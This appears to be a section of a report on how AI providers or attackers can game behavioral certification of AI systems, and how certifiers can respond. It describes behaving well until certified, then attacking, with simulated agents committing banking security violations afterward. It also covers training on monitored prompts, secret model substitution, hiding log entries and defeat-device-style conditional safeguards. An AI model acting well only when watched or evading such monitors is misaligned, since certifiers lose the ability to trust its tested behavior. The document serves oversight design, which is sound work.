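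The method addresses fairness audits. In an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of excess difference in approval rates by changing only two answers. To catch such changes, the auditor includes a few *canaries*, questions whose true answers it has already obtained elsewhere, perhaps from the provider's public service. The table gives Godinot and colleagues' calculations for a provider that wants to hide half of its unfairness from an auditor with 50 canaries.

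| What the model predicts, and the groups compared | Answers changed, known audit set | Answers changed, hidden audit set | Chance of detection, known set | Chance of detection, hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set quadruples the number of answers the provider changes and roughly doubles the chance of detection, though detection remains very unlikely when one group is small, as in the last row. The size of the gain depends on how sure the provider wants to be of passing. These calculations assume that the candidate set is twice the size of the audit set and that the provider removes the whole difference to improve its chance of passing. A provider content with about an even chance of passing could change half as many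 answers, and the auditor would then be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit.

The provider also sees every candidate question. It could answer them all with a safer model while giving customers the usual one, and only the canaries would expose the switch. The experiments used simple yes-or-no classifiers. A chatbot's random, open-ended answers would make even an honest canary harder to compare. For a behavioral certificate, the method could supplement ordinary customer accounts but not replace them.

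### Behaving well until certified

A provider can also behave well for everyone until it is certified, then stop. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* analyzes an outside attacker who uses this strategy, for instance by tampering with the information an AI agent receives. The argument applies at least as well to a provider, which has more control over the system.

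It rests on three assumptions. The attacker can see when certification happens, the certifier can't withdraw it, and nobody inspects the system afterward. If the attacker does nothing before certification, the certifier's observations are exactly what a safe system would produce, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. Let *S* be the number of trials before a safe system gets its certificate, *n* the total number of trials, and *v* the chance of harm in each trial under attack. The expected number of harmful events after certification is then

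*v* × E[max(0, *n* − *S*)]

An attacker that waits until it is certified after the tenth of 40 trials, then attacks in each remaining trial with a 50% chance of success, can expect 15 successes. A stricter test may delay the certificate, but any test that certifies safe systems will also certify an attacker that waits.

The paper's experiments show the tactic is practical in simulation. In one campaign with cooperating robots, the attacker waited for certification and then caused the robots' commanded paths to come too close together in 34 of the next 36 episodes. In another experiment, AI agents handling simulated banking tasks committed 96 security violations after certification in 192 tasks under attack, and none in 191 tasks without an attack.

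Continued monitoring with the power to revoke removes two of the three assumptions. In a further experiment, it reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 scheduled tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current evidence. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 attack-free runs. Part of the reduction came from stopping work, since the agents completed an average of only 12.2 tasks before revocation or the end of the run. Violations per completed task fell from about 0.50 to 0.31.

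If a certifier tests at predictable times, the provider can behave well during each test and relax between them. The certifier can address this by sending prompts at random times throughout the week, which is also the remedy for short failures like Grok's. The same applies after a suspension, when the provider has a strong incentive to be careful until it gets its certificate back.

### Training on the monitored prompts

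If the certifier reuses prompts, the provider can train its model to refuse those prompts and little else. The provider receives every prompt sent to its service, so after a year it has about 104,000 examples. It may not intend to cheat, since the prompts could enter its training data along with other users' conversations.

The certifier can check whether a provider has trained its model on old test prompts by comparing them with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose 2,000 old prompts produce 4 harmful answers and 2,000 new ones produce 24. If the training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur in about one of every 11,000 such comparisons. Only the new prompts should count toward the limit. If the rate of harmful answers to those falls too, the provider has improved its model, and the certifier has no reason to object to the method.

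New prompts are less useful if they all resemble the old ones. A provider could learn the habits of a single team of prompt writers, so the certifier should employ several teams that work separately and should also adapt prompts from real user requests.

For checks on which model is answering, the certifier can use questions that are easier to replace. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses harmless factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones that it consistently gets wrong. On 16 services, the method detected all 155 model substitutions that would have made economic sense, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In simulations, it still detected 95% of cases when only 15% of requests went to a substitute. Each check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the tester has recorded the model's normal answers. Such checks make it hard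 for a provider to secretly route requests to a cheaper model.

### Moving the baseline in small steps

If the certifier allows each update to raise the behavior rate by up to 20% over the previous version, the increases can compound over successive updates.

| Updates since certification | Behavior rate | Expected harmful answers in 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 48 |
| 1 | 0.72% | 58 |
| 2 | 0.86% | 69 |
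| 3 | 1.04% | 83 |
| 5 | 1.49% | 119 |
| 10 | 3.72% | 297 |

The third update takes the model past its 1% limit, and the tenth takes it to more than six times its original rate of harmful answers. Testing each version against the previous one would rarely detect the increase. Even if two versions were equally safe, the newer one would by chance give at least ten more harmful answers in 8,000 about one time in six. The provider can also plausibly argue that the current version is the natural comparison because it is the one people use.

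Keeping the original baseline, as recommended earlier for slow drift, closes this loophole too. If the model improves, the certifier should lower the baseline only if the provider asks for a stricter certificate, which the provider could advertise. If every improvement lowered the baseline, a provider that cut its rate to 0.3% would face a stricter standard than one that had stayed at 0.6%, so it might hold the improvement back.

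A provider can also distort the baseline before monitoring starts. If the provider alternated between harmful-answer rates of 0.3% and 0.9% during the baseline weeks, the average would still be 12 harmful answers, but the standard deviation would double from about 3.5 to 7. A Shewhart chart based on those weeks would signal at 33 harmful answers instead of 23. The certifier should therefore not set the chart's bounds until somebody has explained the extra variation.

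### Renaming the model

A rule that counts breaches over six months needs six months of results for the same product. Under the rule described earlier, a provider loses its certification if two of six four-week periods have at least 112 harmful answers. If it released the model under a new name every four weeks and the count restarted each time, no name would have more than one bad period.

Ordinary product turnover can have the same effect. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four models in September 2025 by having them decide whether to invest in imaginary startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. When Facchini returned a year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the service used for the test. The fourth had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers promised between zero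 and six months' notice of such changes, in documents they could edit, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that Facchini could check.

The replacements still favored founders from elite universities, though by different amounts. Facchini concludes that auditors should examine classes of models instead of single versions, that every answer should carry a record of the version that produced it, and that a change of model should trigger a new audit.

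A certifier can apply this by attaching the certificate to a service, such as the provider's general chatbot, and carrying the count of bad periods over to whatever model runs it next. The inherited count is a reason to suspect the new model but doesn't measure its behavior, since even in Facchini's study the size of the bias changed. Keeping the count would be unfair to a provider that had replaced a bad model with a good one, so that provider should be able to clear it by passing the full test for a new certificate.

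### Withholding data and explaining breaches away

Some evidence exists only in the provider's records. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public database that regulators can search for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams than they would have with other search terms. Godinot and colleagues also mention platforms that delayed or never supplied data they had promised to researchers.

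A certifier can count missing test results as breaches, as the Basel banking rules do, but that doesn't help if a provider leaves harmful conversations out of its logs. The certifier can require the provider to submit a cryptographic digest of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log, and later inspect entries chosen at random. It can also send prompts from ordinary accounts and check that those conversations appear in the log. If the model gives harmful answers to 1% of these prompts, a thousand prompts would produce about ten. If the provider had deleted half of all harmful answers at random, the chance that all ten remained would be about 1 in 1,000.

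Explanations are harder to police because some are true. In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and added that they met the limits on the only test cycle European law prescribed. A car with a defeat device could also meet those limits, since the device exists to pass that test.

In the US, a manufacturer's application must list every *auxiliary emission control device*, meaning any feature that changes how the emission controls work, with a justification and the conditions it senses (ICCT, 2016). EU law recognized effectively identical exceptions but had different rules for obtaining them and for penalties. Advance disclosure matters because many suspicious features have a possible innocent purpose. ICCT (2019) lists suspected devices that weakened emission controls at outdoor temperatures around 12°C, or according to the time or distance since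 the engine started. A manufacturer could say that some of these protect the engine, but that explanation is more believable if the manufacturer gave it before anyone found the devices.

An AI provider could list every condition under which its safeguards change, such as the customer's age, the country or server load, and give a reason for each. The certifier would test under those conditions and treat any change under an undeclared condition as a breach. After a bad result, an explanation could reduce the sanction but not erase the result. The explanation should also lead to a prediction that the certifier can test. For example, if the provider blames a server fault, its test results should return to normal once it has fixed the fault.

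Regulators don't always need to find the mechanism. A later analysis by the ICCT uses expected engine behavior and other test data to set emission levels above which a prohibited device is either likely or almost certain. A certifier could similarly treat a large gap between the results from its two kinds of account as a sign of gaming, and ask the provider to explain it.

### Staying close to the limit

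A model with a rate of 0.95% is within its 1% limit, even if the rate rose because its provider weakened the filters. The certifier may examine the change but has no grounds for a sanction. If customers would object to a rate of 0.95%, the limit is too high. Publishing each model's measured rate would also give providers a commercial reason to stay well below the limit.

The more serious tactic is to stay slightly above the limit, where the test is weak. When the betting test is tuned to a rate of 1.5%, the gambler loses money on average if the true rate is below about 1.23%, so the test may never signal. With 10 million harmful requests a week, a provider at 1.2% would give about 20,000 more harmful answers a week than its certificate permits, or roughly a million a year.

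*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* gives the general result that excess harm can grow in proportion to time when the test is tuned to one rate. When the test covers many rates, the excess grows no faster than roughly the square root of time. In one of the robot simulations, the worst expected excess over 100 trials was about 35 events with the single-rate test and 14 with the many-rate test.

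In the running example, a certifier that put half its stake on a rate of 1.2% would catch that provider after about 40,000 prompts, or 20 weeks. If the provider's rate were 1.1%, even a bet tuned to exactly that rate would take about 141,000 prompts, or 70 weeks. The renewal test would stop that provider sooner.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Repairs to the tests increase the chance of catching a cheat, but the provider will also consider what it stands to gain. Cheating doesn't pay if

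chance of detection × penalty > gain

A huge penalty may fail to deter a company that thinks it is unlikely to get caught. Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* also lists a 2016 settlement of up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back or repairing cars. Together these come to about $32,000 for each affected US vehicle. If cheating had saved $500 a car (an invented figure), it would have looked profitable to a company that put its chance of getting caught below about 1.6%.

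A certifier can also use the formula to decide how often to carry out expensive checks, such as inspecting the provider's servers. If weaker filters would save the provider $1 million a month, detection would cost it $20 million, and an inspection catches 90% of cheats, the certifier has to inspect in at least 5.6% of months, or about one in 18, to deter cheating. The provider must not be able to predict which months. If its certificate were worth only $1 million and the contract imposed no other penalty, even monthly inspections wouldn't be enough. The contract should therefore penalize deception with fines or the loss of a deposit, in addition to revocation.

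Inspections that deter all cheating can also look like a waste of money, because inspectors find nothing. If the certifier then cuts inspections, cheating becomes profitable again.

A good test can also discourage bad applicants from applying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. The trial leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test hadn't changed.

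To keep out applicants who know they should fail, the regulator has to ensure that

chance that a bad product passes × value of approval ≤ cost of applying

In the drug example, cutting the false approval rate from 5% to 0.5% is enough to keep bad applicants from expecting a profit. Bates and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the reward can grow with the evidence. Bad applicants can't expect to profit if and only if the reward divided by the cost of applying is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for a bad product.

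Suppose an AI certificate is worth $20 million to a provider and an application costs $100,000. If the certifier accepts up to 62 harmful answers in 8,000, a model exactly at the limit has about a 2% chance of passing. Each attempt is worth over $400,000 on average, so the provider has a financial incentive to keep applying even if it expects to fail. With a cut-off of 57, the chance falls to about 0.4% and an attempt is worth about $80,000, less than it costs. The stricter cut-off also lowers the chance of passing for a model that gives harmful answers 0.6% of the time, from about 98% to 91%. Alternatively, the certifier could keep the cut-off at 62 and raise the fee to about $450,000, though this would shut out small providers.

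The model assumes that applicants know how good their products are and that the regulator knows what approval is worth. Applicants who dislike risk would be even less likely to bluff, but those with good products might not apply either. The model also assumes that the trial measures the real product, so it offers no protection against a defeat device.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the result to evidence that builds up over time, when an applicant can stop as soon as the results look good. If the applicant receives the whole reward at the end, the reward divided by the entry cost has to be an e-process. If the reward comes in stages, each stage's reward is divided by the level of evidence it requires, and the sum must not exceed the entry cost. With a $100,000 fee, the certifier could grant a limited certificate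 worth $1 million when the evidence of compliance reaches 20, and a full one worth another $19 million when it reaches 380. Each stage adds $50,000 to the sum.

Even an honestly certified provider may be tempted to route some requests to a cheaper model. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show that simply paying for performance may not prevent this if customers can leave at any time. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the one that costs less per success. In their benchmark data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.4 times as much. Paying only if every task succeeds doesn't work either, because a customer who leaves after the first failure pays nothing.

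The proposed solution ties payment to a sequential test of whether the answers came from the better model, so the provider prefers to use that model no matter when the customer leaves. Designing the cheapest such contract requires knowing how often each model succeeds, but the solution also includes an approximation for when these rates are unknown. A certifier could use the same idea by holding part of the provider's fee as a deposit and returning it as evidence of compliance accumulates.

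### Published or secret thresholds

A certifier probably gains little by keeping its cut-off secret to stop providers from aiming for it. A provider that didn't know whether it would lose its certificate at 0.8% or 1.2% would probably stay below 0.8%, but the certifier could get the same result by publishing a limit of 0.8%. A secret cut-off also may not stay secret for long, because a provider can let its rate rise slowly until the certifier reacts.

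The case for publishing revocation thresholds is strong. A provider that may lose a major product is entitled to know what would cause that, and it can't appeal effectively against a number it has never seen. A certifier with a secret threshold could move it to spare a large client or punish a critic, and nobody outside would know. The provider's customers also need the number to understand what certification means.

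Deterrence also depends on publishing the test. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models a regulator that announces its test before applicants decide whether to apply. A bad applicant that doesn't know how strict the test is may overestimate its chances and apply.

Volkswagen's software recognized the emissions test by its speed profile, so keeping the emission limit secret would not have stopped the cheating, although people sometimes cite the case as a reason for secrecy. The monitor in the banking experiment also reduced violations when the attacker knew its rule. A certifier can therefore publish what counts as harmful, the limit, the statistical test, the cut-offs and the sanctions, while keeping secret the prompts, the accounts and when it uses them.

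Secret prompts raise a smaller fairness problem, since a hostile certifier could choose unusually hard ones. The certifier can publish a digest of each set before using it, so that it can later prove it didn't pick the prompts after seeing the answers. An independent reviewer can check that the prompts match the published definition. The provider also needs to see the prompts behind any answers it wants to dispute. An appeal against 98 harmful answers would expose 98 prompts, and the certifier would then have to retire that small part of its set of 8,000.
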